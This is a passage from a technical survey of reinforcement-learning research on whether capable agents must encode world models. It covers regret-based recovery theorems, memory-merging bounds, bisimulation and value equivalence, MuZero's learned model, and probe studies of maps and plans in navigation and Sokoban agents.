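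To estimate a transition probability, the observer adds up the agent's probability of betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to the number of tries N, subtracts one half, and divides by N. For the optimal agent on the slippery floor, this again gives 0.695. Nayebi's Theorem 1 bounds the average error over all transitions:

average error ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N

Here δ̄ is the average regret, and t and c depend on how one-sided a bet must be to have a clear favourite. If a clear favourite must have at least a 75% chance, then t is about 1.7 and c is ⅔. With an average regret of 0.1, the second term is then 0.15. A stricter definition of a clear favourite can bring the second term down towards 0.1, but makes the first term larger. Extra tries don't reduce the second term.

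The average-regret guarantee is weaker than the worst-case theorem, in which enough depth makes up for almost any regret. An agent with low average regret may know nothing about a few transitions, as long as it bets well on the rest. The weaker guarantee describes trained agents more realistically, but it allows large gaps in what they know.

Cifuentes allows random choices but keeps the worst-case condition. The regret must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin on every bet wins half the time, and its choices reveal nothing about a world model. For the slippery floor, with 100 tries and a regret of 0.1, the bound is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that never randomises.

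### Predictions under hidden state

So far the agent has seen the full state. Richens and colleagues left open what it would have to learn if part of the state were hidden. Nayebi and Cifuentes answer versions of this question that differ in how they define success.

Nayebi defines a world model by what the agent will observe. A test consists of a planned sequence of actions and a set of observations that count as success, such as "open the left door and see cheese". Given its history so far, the agent bets for or against success. Theorem 2 shows that an agent with low average regret seldom bets the wrong way when one outcome is clearly more likely. Such an agent must distinguish probable outcomes from improbable ones, but its bets need not reveal how probable they are. For example, the agent bets on seeing the cheese whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments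 in which an optimal agent makes the same bet on every test after a certain history, even though the probabilities differ.

Theorem 3 avoids this problem by posing each test at several thresholds. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery that it wins with a known probability λ. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with λ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the cheese is there with probability 0.6, the agent prefers the test to six of the lotteries, and if the probability is 0.9, it prefers the test to nine. The observer's estimate is the fraction of lotteries that the agent turns down. With K thresholds and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten thresholds and an optimal agent, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15.

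These tests can be a single step long, so even the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead can reveal transition probabilities if it has to compare each action with a lottery of known odds. The result about one-step goals therefore depends on the absence of such lotteries as well as on the short horizon.

Theorem 3 recovers a separate prediction for each test and history. Theorem 4 recovers a rule for updating those predictions, which is closer to a transition function. It assumes that a finite set of core predictions is enough to describe the situation, and that each action and observation changes them linearly, through a matrix. The observer poses threshold bets on the core tests and on versions of those tests that begin one step earlier. Repeating this after enough different histories lets the observer solve for each matrix. Nayebi suggests this could work in restricted settings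 that the experimenter can reset.

Cifuentes defines success by the true states, even if the agent can't see them, so the theorem holds even in a world where every state looks the same. After its first move, the agent can wander at random. It will eventually have tried "right" from the slippery cell 100 times, which settles its bet, without knowing that it was there. Only the first move matters, and choosing it well requires knowing the probability.

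In such a world, an agent could not learn that probability from observation alone. It would have to learn it from being told which bets it had won, or get the number from somewhere else. Cifuentes also points out that the requirement disappears if the goals refer to observations instead. If everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal at such goals without knowing anything about the hidden transitions. The theorem might also fail if there were a time penalty, because wandering would no longer be an optimal way to win.

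### Models of part of the environment

A capable agent might also ignore actions it has no use for. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are competent only with the actions a situation affords, meaning those that reliably do what the agent intends. For example, a situation affords picking up a block when the robot's gripper is next to it, but not when the gripper is across the room.

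Their theorem recovers transition probabilities only for afforded pairs of state and action. It allows the agent's regret to exceed a limit ζ on a randomly drawn task, provided this happens with probability below δ. If ζ and δ are both 0.1 and the tasks have a depth of 100, the typical error is about 0.055, and the probability of an error above 0.155 is below about 1.5%.

These figures assume that failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that overestimates how well its gripper holds a wet block will probably get many of the bets about wet blocks wrong in the same direction.

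Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the effects of actions, and a search procedure used its predictions to plan. In one version, the language model first listed the afforded actions, and the search considered only those. With three blocks and a limit of four search simulations, this version found a rewarding state after 2.75 simulations on average and finished the task in five steps. The version that considered all actions found no reward and never finished. With seven blocks, the version limited to afforded actions scored an average of 0.21 in the test environment, and the other averaged −0.84. Each version had only four runs.

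The results suggest that a planner can do better with a model that covers fewer actions, which somewhat supports the idea that leaving things out is useful. They do not test the recovery theorem, because the researchers supplied the language model as a predictor from the start rather than reconstructing a model from the agent's choices.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) goes further by treating each transition separately, because general agents are not equally good at everything. Its guarantee for each transition depends only on how well the agent does at goals that involve that transition. For example, an agent might have an accurate model of one corridor but no model of the next.

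### How much the theorems assume

The recovery procedure requires an agent that accepts goals as input. An agent trained only to reach cheese can't accept a bet about 100 slippery steps as a goal. An observer can still learn something from the agent's ordinary choices, such as choosing a slippery route instead of a dry detour, but one task provides only a few such comparisons. Agents that follow instructions come closer to what the theorems require.

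These agents also differ from the ones in the claim about stability because they pursue whatever goal they receive and have no lasting goal of their own. The theorem implies that they encode the transition function, but it doesn't establish what they would aim for if nobody gave them a goal.

The choice of bets makes the result less surprising. Cifuentes notes that these goals depend on the world only through the one probability in question, and that an agent can win by picking the right first move and then moving at random. Competence at such a goal is hardly different from knowing the probability. Richens and colleagues regard their goals as simple tasks that one might reasonably expect a general agent to manage, and they think many other sets of tasks would also suffice. That is plausible, but they have not shown that everyday tasks would. The maintenance robot's choice shows only whether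 the repair is more likely to succeed than the search for an engineer. To recover a precise probability, the observer needs many choices between options that are almost equally likely to succeed, and ordinary work may provide few of them.

The observer must also know the goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their procedure, which recovers the transition function from an agent's policy and goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the goal from the policy and the transition function. An observer who knows only the policy may be unable to determine either. If an agent heads for an empty corner, its goal may be to reach the corner, or its goal may be to reach cheese that its world model wrongly places there.

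Finally, the theorems show that the information is in the policy as a whole. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose an agent moves around an empty room of 25 cells. With four actions and 25 possible next cells, there are 2,500 transitions, and 101 bets for each if the agent gets 100 tries. The agent could look up its first move for each of these 252,500 bets in a table, then wander aimlessly, and win as often as any agent could. An observer could recover every transition probability from the table, although the agent never calculates with these probabilities and would be useless at most other tasks.

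The difference matters if the floor dries. An agent with a separate model could change one probability and revise every plan that depends on it. An agent with the table would need a new entry for each bet whose answer has changed, and it would have no way to work out which bets those are.

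## What an agent's memory must keep and what it can discard

The recovery theorems apply to agents that can pursue many goals, and these agents' policies must encode so much detail because the goals are varied. An agent with a single goal can be optimal while encoding very little about its environment. It can also merge many states and histories that a full description would separate, though merging the wrong ones reduces its reward.

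### How little one goal requires

Harwood and colleagues measure how much an observer learns about an environment from the optimal policy for one reward function. The environment has n states and m actions. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The observer starts by giving equal weight to every possible set of transition probabilities (a uniform prior). Learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

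With three states and two actions, the policy provides three bits. The environment has 12 free parameters, because each of the six state-action pairs has three next-state probabilities that must add up to 1, which leaves two free. Writing down 12 real numbers exactly would take infinitely many bits. The gap widens in larger environments. With 600 states and four actions, the policy provides 1,200 bits, while the environment has more than 1.4 million free parameters.

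The proof uses a symmetry between actions. In some environments with states A, B and C and actions x and y, the best policy is to take x in A, y in B and x in C. Swapping the effects of x and y in A turns each of these into an environment where the best policy is to take y in A, y in B and x in C, because this now leads to the same behaviour as the original policy did before the swap. The swap matches environments one to one and preserves volume, so the two policies are optimal in equally large sets of environments. Similar swaps connect all eight policies.

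Policies tie only in a set of environments with zero volume, so the eight policies divide the space of environments into eight equal parts. Learning which part contains the true environment gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. The swaps work for any reward function, and the result is the same whether the agent maximises discounted, time-averaged or finite-horizon reward.

The three bits record which action is better in each state for this reward, but none of the transition probabilities. Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the implicit world model that an optimal agent needs, but the figure depends on the prior. A choice among eight policies conveys at most three bits, and it conveys less to an observer who already knows something about the environment. Someone who knows the layout of the grid room and the effects of the moves learns nothing about the room from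 an optimal policy. The result extends only to priors that stay the same when the actions are relabelled, which rules out a prior on which "right" usually moves the agent to the right.

### What an agent cannot afford to forget

An agent that sees only part of the state has to carry information forward in memory. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi proves a limit on how much of that information the agent can lose.

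Suppose an agent sees cheese in the left or right arm of a maze, then reaches a junction that looks the same in either case. In one episode out of five, someone moves the cheese to the other arm before the agent reaches the junction. The cheese is then on the left with probability 0.8 if the agent saw it there, and 0.2 if the agent saw it on the right. The agent has to bet on whether going left will lead to the cheese.

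If the agent's memory merges these two histories, the agent must bet the same way after both. Always betting on "left" is best after the first history, but after the second it wins with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, a regret of 0.75. The average regret over the two histories is 0.375. Tossing a coin is no better, because the agent then wins with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, a regret of 0.375 after either history.

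Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises this to many histories and tests. Each draw consists of a test and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. A draw is a harmful merge if the agent has the same memory state after both histories, but the test succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. If a fraction q of draws are harmful merges, then

average regret ≥ q · c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

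In the maze, the margin γ is 0.3, so c(γ) is 0.75. If 20% of draws are harmful merges, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.75/2 = 0.075, even if the agent bets perfectly on all the others. An agent with an average regret of 0.03 can therefore have harmful merges on at most 8% of draws. The minimum regret from forgetting is smaller when the bets are close. With a margin of 0.05 and harmful merges on 20% of draws, it is about 0.018.

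Under the theorem, an agent can merge histories that require the same bet, or that differ only in ways that don't affect any test. Nayebi accepts this and holds that whether an agent needs any given internal structure depends on the tasks.

If the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about cheese and questions about doors, the limit applies within each block (Corollary 3), though it is weaker for rare blocks. At a margin of 0.3, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 can harmfully merge at most 3% of draws in a block that makes up 90% of the tests, but up to 27% in a block that makes up the other 10%. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, meaning that memory must keep the distinctions each block needs but could hold them all in one undivided list of numbers.

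Corollary 4 covers hidden regimes. Suppose the floor is dry in some episodes and icy in others, but always looks the same. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.9 on the dry floor and 0.2 on ice. An agent that has slipped several times can tell which floor it is on, and must remember this to bet well on its next step. The corollary limits how often an agent with low regret can merge two regimes that call for opposite confident bets. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to emotions, in that they influence many decisions at once. An agent can still forget which regime it is in if the regime never changes its bets.

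Corollary 5 gives conditions under which two agents come to make the same distinctions between histories. Each history has a list that gives the right bet on every test, with a blank where neither outcome is likely enough to reach the margin. The first condition is that both agents' regret tends to zero on the same tests. The second is that any two histories with different lists call for opposite confident bets on at least one test. The third is that each agent's memory is minimal, meaning that it merges all histories with identical lists. Under these conditions, the two memories divide the histories into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently.

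Without the minimality assumption, an agent with low regret might remember the colour of every wall it had passed. Wentworth's theorem about memory also requires the assumption that the regulator stores as little as possible. When Nayebi writes that competence "compresses admissible representations", the compression applies to the range of memories compatible with low regret, and any one of those memories can still be full of useless detail.

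### Ordering representations by what they discard

Whether it is safe to merge two states depends on what the agent will use the merged description for. Suppose the grid room has a clock with 12 positions, and its hand advances one position with every move. The clock is perfectly predictable and doesn't affect the reward. The room now has 600 × 12 = 7,200 states, and the agent can see which one it is in.

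Bisimulation is a strict standard for merging states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines a grouping of states as a bisimulation if, for every action, any two states in the same group give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. When part of the state is hidden, the definition applies to histories instead.

States that differ only in the clock satisfy both conditions, so merging them reduces the 7,200 states to 600. In an open, dry room, no bisimulation can reduce them further, because for any two of the 600 arrangements, some sequence of moves produces different rewards. *DeepMDP* (2019) points out that merging bisimilar states loses nothing the agent needs to solve the task. But it also notes that bisimulations are not unique and that keeping every state separate always counts as one, so an agent can meet the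 definition while still tracking the clock.

A self-predictive representation applies the same standard to the code that an agent computes from its history. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) requires that the code and an action together determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next code. A code that includes the clock can predict the clock's next position, so this requirement allows the code to include the clock or leave it out. The reward condition rules out trivial codes, such as one that always equals 7, which predicts its own next value perfectly but contains no information about the room.

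Ni and colleagues compare this standard with a stricter and a looser one. An observation-predictive code must predict what the agent will see next, so it has to include the clock. A looser code only has to determine the optimal value of each action, a property called Q\*-irrelevance. They prove that every observation-predictive code is self-predictive and that every self-predictive code is Q\*-irrelevant, but that neither statement holds in reverse. In the room with the clock, the smallest possible codes are as follows:

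| What the code must determine | Fewest groups | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and next observation | 7,200 | Must stay |
| Reward and next group (coarsest bisimulation) | 600 | Can go |
| Optimal value of each move | 180 | Can go |
| One best move | 4 | Can go |

The difference between 600 and 180 groups matters most for world models. Suppose the agent is not next to a wall, and the cheese is either one cell right and two up or two cells right and one up. In both cases the cheese is three moves away, "right" and "up" are equally good, and "left" and "down" are equally bad. Each action therefore has the same optimal value in both cases, and a code with 180 groups merges them. But after one move right, another move right is a mistake in the first case and a good choice in the second, so the merged code does not determine which group comes next. An agent with this code could act perfectly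 if it looked at the room again after each move, but it could not use the code to plan ahead.

Model-free training, if it succeeds completely, guarantees only that the agent's code determines the optimal values. Ni and colleagues show what it would take to reach the stricter standard. If the values are correct and the code also predicts its own next value, the reward follows by subtraction:

r = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)]

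With γ = 0.9 and the cheese three moves away, the best move has a value of 0.81 and the best move after it has a value of 0.9. The formula gives a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which is correct because the agent has not reached the cheese yet. Adding a self-prediction objective to model-free training can therefore produce a compressed world model, but the agent is then no longer learning from reward alone.

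### Models that need only get the values right

Value equivalence applies to models rather than codes. Planning algorithms use a model to update estimates of value. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

that is, the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same update for every combination of the two.

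Suppose a model of the room predicts every move correctly but has the clock running backwards. Its updates match the true ones for any function v that depends only on the positions of the agent and the cheese. If the set of functions also includes one that equals 1 when the clock's hand points to 3 and 0 otherwise, the updates for that function differ and the equivalence fails.

Adding policies and functions therefore narrows the set of equivalent models until only the true model remains, so how much a model can leave out depends on which policies and functions are chosen. In the environment with three states and two actions, two functions can be enough to single out the true model. Suppose the model already has the right rewards, and the policies cover both actions in every state. Correct updates for one non-constant function fix one number for each of the six pairs of state and action,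 which reduces the 12 free parameters to six. A second, suitably different function fixes the rest.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement. A model only has to give the correct long-run value of each chosen policy, without getting every intermediate update right. The paper proves that if the values of all deterministic policies are correct, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. It also shows that a model can assign any behaviour to features that do not affect the values of the chosen policies. A model with the backwards clock passes this test if none of the chosen policies uses the clock. It fails if one of them is "wait until the hand points to 3, then go to the cheese", because the model gets the waiting time wrong.

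### Predictable features and relevant ones

Unlike the clock, which is predictable but irrelevant, some features are relevant but unpredictable. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, used small artificial images to test what happens to such a feature when an agent learns to predict without regard to reward. A patch in the corner was randomly light or dark at each step, and the agent earned a reward only if its action matched the patch. The rest of the image changed in a regular pattern unrelated to the reward.

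Pendharkar trained the same encoder, a network that turns images into codes, on several objectives. When the objective was to predict the next code, a simple classifier could read the patch from the code with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Three variants that also used information about actions did about the same, at 0.52. Adding the objective of predicting reward raised the accuracy to 1.00. An encoder that learned to reconstruct the whole image also retained the patch perfectly, but in other tests it retained irrelevant features too.

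When Pendharkar increased the code's size from 16 to 1,024 numbers, the accuracy without reward rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. Labelling 2% of the transitions with their rewards raised the accuracy to 0.77. These experiments used simple images and three training runs for each condition, so they show that the failure can occur but not how common it is.

Prediction alone also gives an agent no reason to discard a clock. *H-JEPA* (2026) analyses how encoders of this kind can end up representing only the unchanging background, and notes that its argument cannot separate a clock or a fan from that background, because both move predictably. Reward distinguishes the clock from the patch. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) therefore trains its code to predict the reward and the next code, the two conditions of bisimulation, so that the agent can ignore distractions.

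### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known test of a model designed only around values. Its designers built in a model but did not train it to predict what the system would see. An encoder turns the observation into a hidden state. From that state and an action, a dynamics network predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Another network estimates the value of each hidden state and suggests actions. Training runs the model for a few steps alongside recorded play and adjusts all the networks to improve their predictions of rewards, values and actions. During play, MuZero uses the model to search through possible sequences of actions, concentrating on those the network suggests.

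Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training objective limits how wrong the model can be about the values of policies, so reducing the objective to zero would produce a value-equivalent model. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues examined what training produced in practice, using 80 agents trained across three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout.

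The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over short horizons, but their errors grew with the horizon, even for the policy that had generated their training data. The errors were larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot reliably find a better policy if the model's reward predictions for it are wrong.

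He and colleagues then removed the network's suggestions, so the search weighted all actions equally. They also replaced the network's value estimates with simulated play in the model, to isolate the model's contribution. Searching with MuZero's model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and worked only partly in the pole task. Restoring the suggestions helped, apparently because they kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may have helped mainly by improving how the system represented values and policies, rather than by letting it discover new plans. They caution that the findings may not apply to systems with additional training objectives.

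Several later systems have such objectives. EfficientZero, which Murphy describes, adds a loss for predicting the next hidden state, which brings its objective closer to the self-predictive standard. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) instead trained versions of MuZero to reconstruct observations from their hidden states, for two board games and three Atari games. For the Atari games, they also trained the dynamics network to match the hidden states that the encoder produced from later observations.

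Errors still built up as the model predicted further ahead, but less in the board games, where the reconstructed positions stayed roughly accurate through whole games. In the Atari games, they stayed accurate for five steps, the furthest the model had predicted in training, and then deteriorated. Guei and colleagues found that planning could correct for many of these errors, although very large searches could still make play worse. Training the model to reconstruct observations, which forced it to retain more of their detail, had no consistent effect on performance. Average scores rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman and fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout.

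*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that a value-aware training objective can favour models that discard randomness that is needed to value actions correctly. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.6 and a state worth 0 otherwise. Training samples a next state from the model and takes the squared difference between its value and the value of the state that actually followed. A correct model's sample is independent of the real outcome, so the two values differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is also the expected loss. A model that always predicts the state worth 1 is wrong only 40% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.4, even though it values the action at 1 instead of 0.6. The paper proposes a corrected objective.

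### When discarding information pays

Bisimulation and value equivalence define which details an agent can drop without loss, and Nayebi's theorem establishes which ones it cannot. None of these results gives an agent a reason to drop anything. That reason has to come from a limit on the agent's capacity, a penalty for using information, or a tendency of training to favour simpler parameter settings.

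In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) limited capacity and trained planners that choose between skills, which are learned routines lasting a fixed number of steps. A driver who can carry out the routine "drive to the shop" only needs to know roughly where in the city the car is, while one who plans each turn separately also needs to know which lane it is in. Huang and colleagues prove that any bisimulation for a set of skills remains one when the agent performs those skills in sequence, and that the resulting longer skills may allow more states to be merged.

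The experiments used simulated robots, including one with four legs, in mazes. Adding noise to the planner's code limited how many bits the code could hold. When the limit was loose, planners with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps did about equally well. As it tightened, those with the shortest skills failed first. For the four-legged robot, one code for 20-step skills held about 56 bits and one for 5-step skills held about 121, yet the smaller code could be used to predict more of the variation in the robot's position (98%, compared with 90% for the larger one).

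With longer skills, the planner's code contained less about the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. The robot still needed that information, but the planner's model was smaller because the routine that carried out each skill handled those details, reading the full observation at every step.

Other methods penalize the use of information instead of limiting it. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty is β times the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how strongly the agent's choice of action depends on the state.

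Suppose a lamp is red or green with equal probability. The left lever gives a reward of 1 when the lamp is red, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 when it is green. An agent that always follows the lamp earns 1 and uses one bit of information, while an agent that ignores the lamp earns 0.5 on average and uses none. If the penalty β is 0.5 per bit, both have a net reward of 0.5. The best policy is to choose the matching lever 80% of the time, which earns 0.8 on average and uses about 0.28 bits, for a net reward of about 0.66. If β falls to 0.25, the best policy matches the lamp about 94% of the time. An irrelevant clock has no influence on the best policy at any positive β, because responding to it would use information without increasing the reward.

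*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalises unpredictable actions. A separate network predicts each action from the previous action and codes for the states before and after it. The agent's reward includes α times the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the chosen action. With base-2 logarithms, an action assigned a probability of 50% lowers the reward by α, and one assigned 95% lowers it by only 0.07α. This favours regular, repeated movements.

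Both penalties depend on what the agent does, so they encourage simpler behaviour without directly encouraging a simpler world model. An agent that consulted a detailed map of the building and then moved right in every state would incur no mutual-information penalty.

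## Models and plans found inside agents trained only on reward

An agent that uses a detailed world model can behave exactly like one that has none, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether training on reward has produced a world model. They mostly use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the position of a wall, from the network's activity. An intervention changes that activity to test whether the agent uses the information.

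### When prediction pays

Model-free training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it favours a world model only where the model leads to better actions than something simpler would. The simplest alternative is a lookup table of situations and responses. A network can extend such a table to new situations by interpolating, which means acting as it learned to act in similar ones. This works if similar situations require similar actions and the network has stored an example close enough to each new situation.

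The table for the grid room has 600 rows, which a small network could easily store. Suppose the experimenter puts walls in eight randomly chosen cells at the start of each episode. There are about 1.1 million ways to place the walls, and about 294 million combinations of walls, agent and cheese. Interpolation also becomes less reliable, because moving a single wall can block the left route and make the right one best. If a typical new room is too different from every stored example, the agent has to work out its response from the room's details.

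In such an environment, a world model can improve gradually. A rough estimate of the layout lets the agent avoid some bad moves, and a better estimate lets it avoid more. Each improvement earns a little extra reward, so training can reinforce it. Where stored responses are good enough, a better model earns no extra reward, so training does not reinforce it.

It is hard to calculate in advance from this argument whether a network of a given size will need a model, because nobody has a general measure of how similar two situations are. The argument also covers only the agent's estimate of the current state, not how the agent gets from that estimate to an action. Still, it makes the testable prediction that agents should develop world models when neither memorised responses nor their current observations are enough, and should tend to do without them otherwise.

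### A predictor that fills gaps

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) hid most of what an agent would normally see. At each step, the agent received the real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, which took the previous observation and action. The policy could not tell real observations from generated ones. Training adjusted the policy and the second network to increase reward, and never compared the generated observations with the real ones.

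In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. Agents that saw only 10% of the real observations still learned to do this, and at 5% they succeeded about half the time. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues used it as a simulated environment, trained new policies entirely inside it, and tested them on the real task. The most useful simulators came from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of observations. Policies trained in some of these simulators could swing the real pole up but balance it only briefly. When agents had seen most of the observations, the second network never learned the dynamics, because the agent could do the task without it.

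The learned models were wrong in ways that barely reduced reward. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a slant. In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model predicted what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left. This supports the idea that training favours a reduced model, since reward shaped only the parts that helped the agent earn it. However, even the parts that could be read as predictions were not essential, because a network with a different design, whose outputs had no obvious relation to the next observation, earned almost as much reward in the same task.

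The designers gave these agents' second network the inputs a predictor needs and passed its output to the policy as if it were an observation. The experiment shows that reward alone can turn a component set up this way into a rough transition model, but not that an ordinary network would develop one without that structure.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind simulated robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house. Each robot sensed only its own movements, so it discovered walls by bumping into them. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Its network had no part designed to hold a world model. Its memory was an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that updates a list of numbers at every step.

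The robots reached the goal 95% of the time in new houses, though by fairly indirect routes. Without memory, they almost never succeeded. To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it at the end of a journey into a second robot trained to use such memories, then sent that robot on the same journey. The second robot cut out detours, and its path efficiency was 13 percentage points higher than that of a similar robot with an empty memory. It did equally well on the return journey.

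A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The predicted and true free space overlapped by an average of 32.5% of their combined area, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained robot taken along the same path. The memory held less information about detours, which a robot gains little from remembering once it has found its way round an obstacle. When the researchers tried to decode where a robot had been, they made larger errors for detours than for the rest of the route.

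Two variations fit the prediction about when models are useful. A robot trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. When robots had a depth camera, the researchers found no convincing evidence of a floor plan in their memories, and they suspect that the camera made simpler solutions possible. Failing to decode a map is only weak evidence that there was none, but both results suggest that an agent can do well in its training conditions without one.

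### Plans in a Sokoban player

A plan, unlike a map, records what the agent is going to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard training set contains 900,000 levels, which produce far too many different positions for a simple table of moves to cover.

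The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of recurrent network. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates these numbers three times, and each update combines information from neighbouring squares. The agent trained model-free for 250 million moves. At Sokoban, DRC agents outperform MuZero, which has a built-in model, and they solve more levels when given extra time to compute. This looks like planning, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

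Bush and colleagues define planning as forming sequences of possible actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. They expected each square to hold its own part of the plan, and looked for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

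Suppose a box is in column 2, its target is in column 6 of the same row, and the agent is about to push the box straight there. The box push direction is then "right" for the squares in columns 2 to 5 and "never" for the square in column 6.

These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode. They then trained linear probes to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers that a layer stored for it. Each probe had 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible labels, which is too few to solve the puzzle by itself.

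The probes of the network's activity were much more accurate than baseline probes that received the board as input. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to each probe's input greatly improved the baseline probes but hardly helped the probes of the network's activity. This suggests that the network had already collected the relevant information at each square.

The plans also improved with time. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra updates, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked.

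To test whether these plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The probe has 32 weights for each label, such as "never". Adding a label's weights to the numbers stored for a square makes the probe more likely to assign that label to the square. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the long route's direction at its start. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

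There were 200 levels for the agent's path and 200 for the route of a box. As a control, the researchers used randomly initialised probes, scaled to have a similar effect on the size of the activity. The success rates were as follows:

| Layer | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random probes | Box route: trained probes | Box route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
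| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some arbitrary changes must have sent the agent the long way quite often. The trained probes were much more consistent, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the trained probes had the smallest advantage.

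The edits marked only the start of the long route, and the agent completed the rest, so the edits did more than force its next move. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also revealed a new plan along that route.

The researchers also examined copies of the network saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The more accurately probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given time to think. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

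### How the network extends and prunes a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC network and could read its plans without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for each square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels, and each forms a picture of the board. In a "box-right" channel, for example, activity is high on the squares from which the agent will push a box right. They identified 59 path channels of this kind, for boxes, for the agent, or for several directions at once.

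Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push one box right from a square and, much later, another box down from the same square.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%, so the number of channels erased explains little of the difference.

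The researchers found part of a transition model in the network's convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that determine how activity at each square depends on its neighbours. Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. In the same way, one kernel spreads activity in the box-right channel one square to the right, so a planned push leads to another from the square where the box would land. A reverse kernel spreads activity left, towards the square the box would have to come from.

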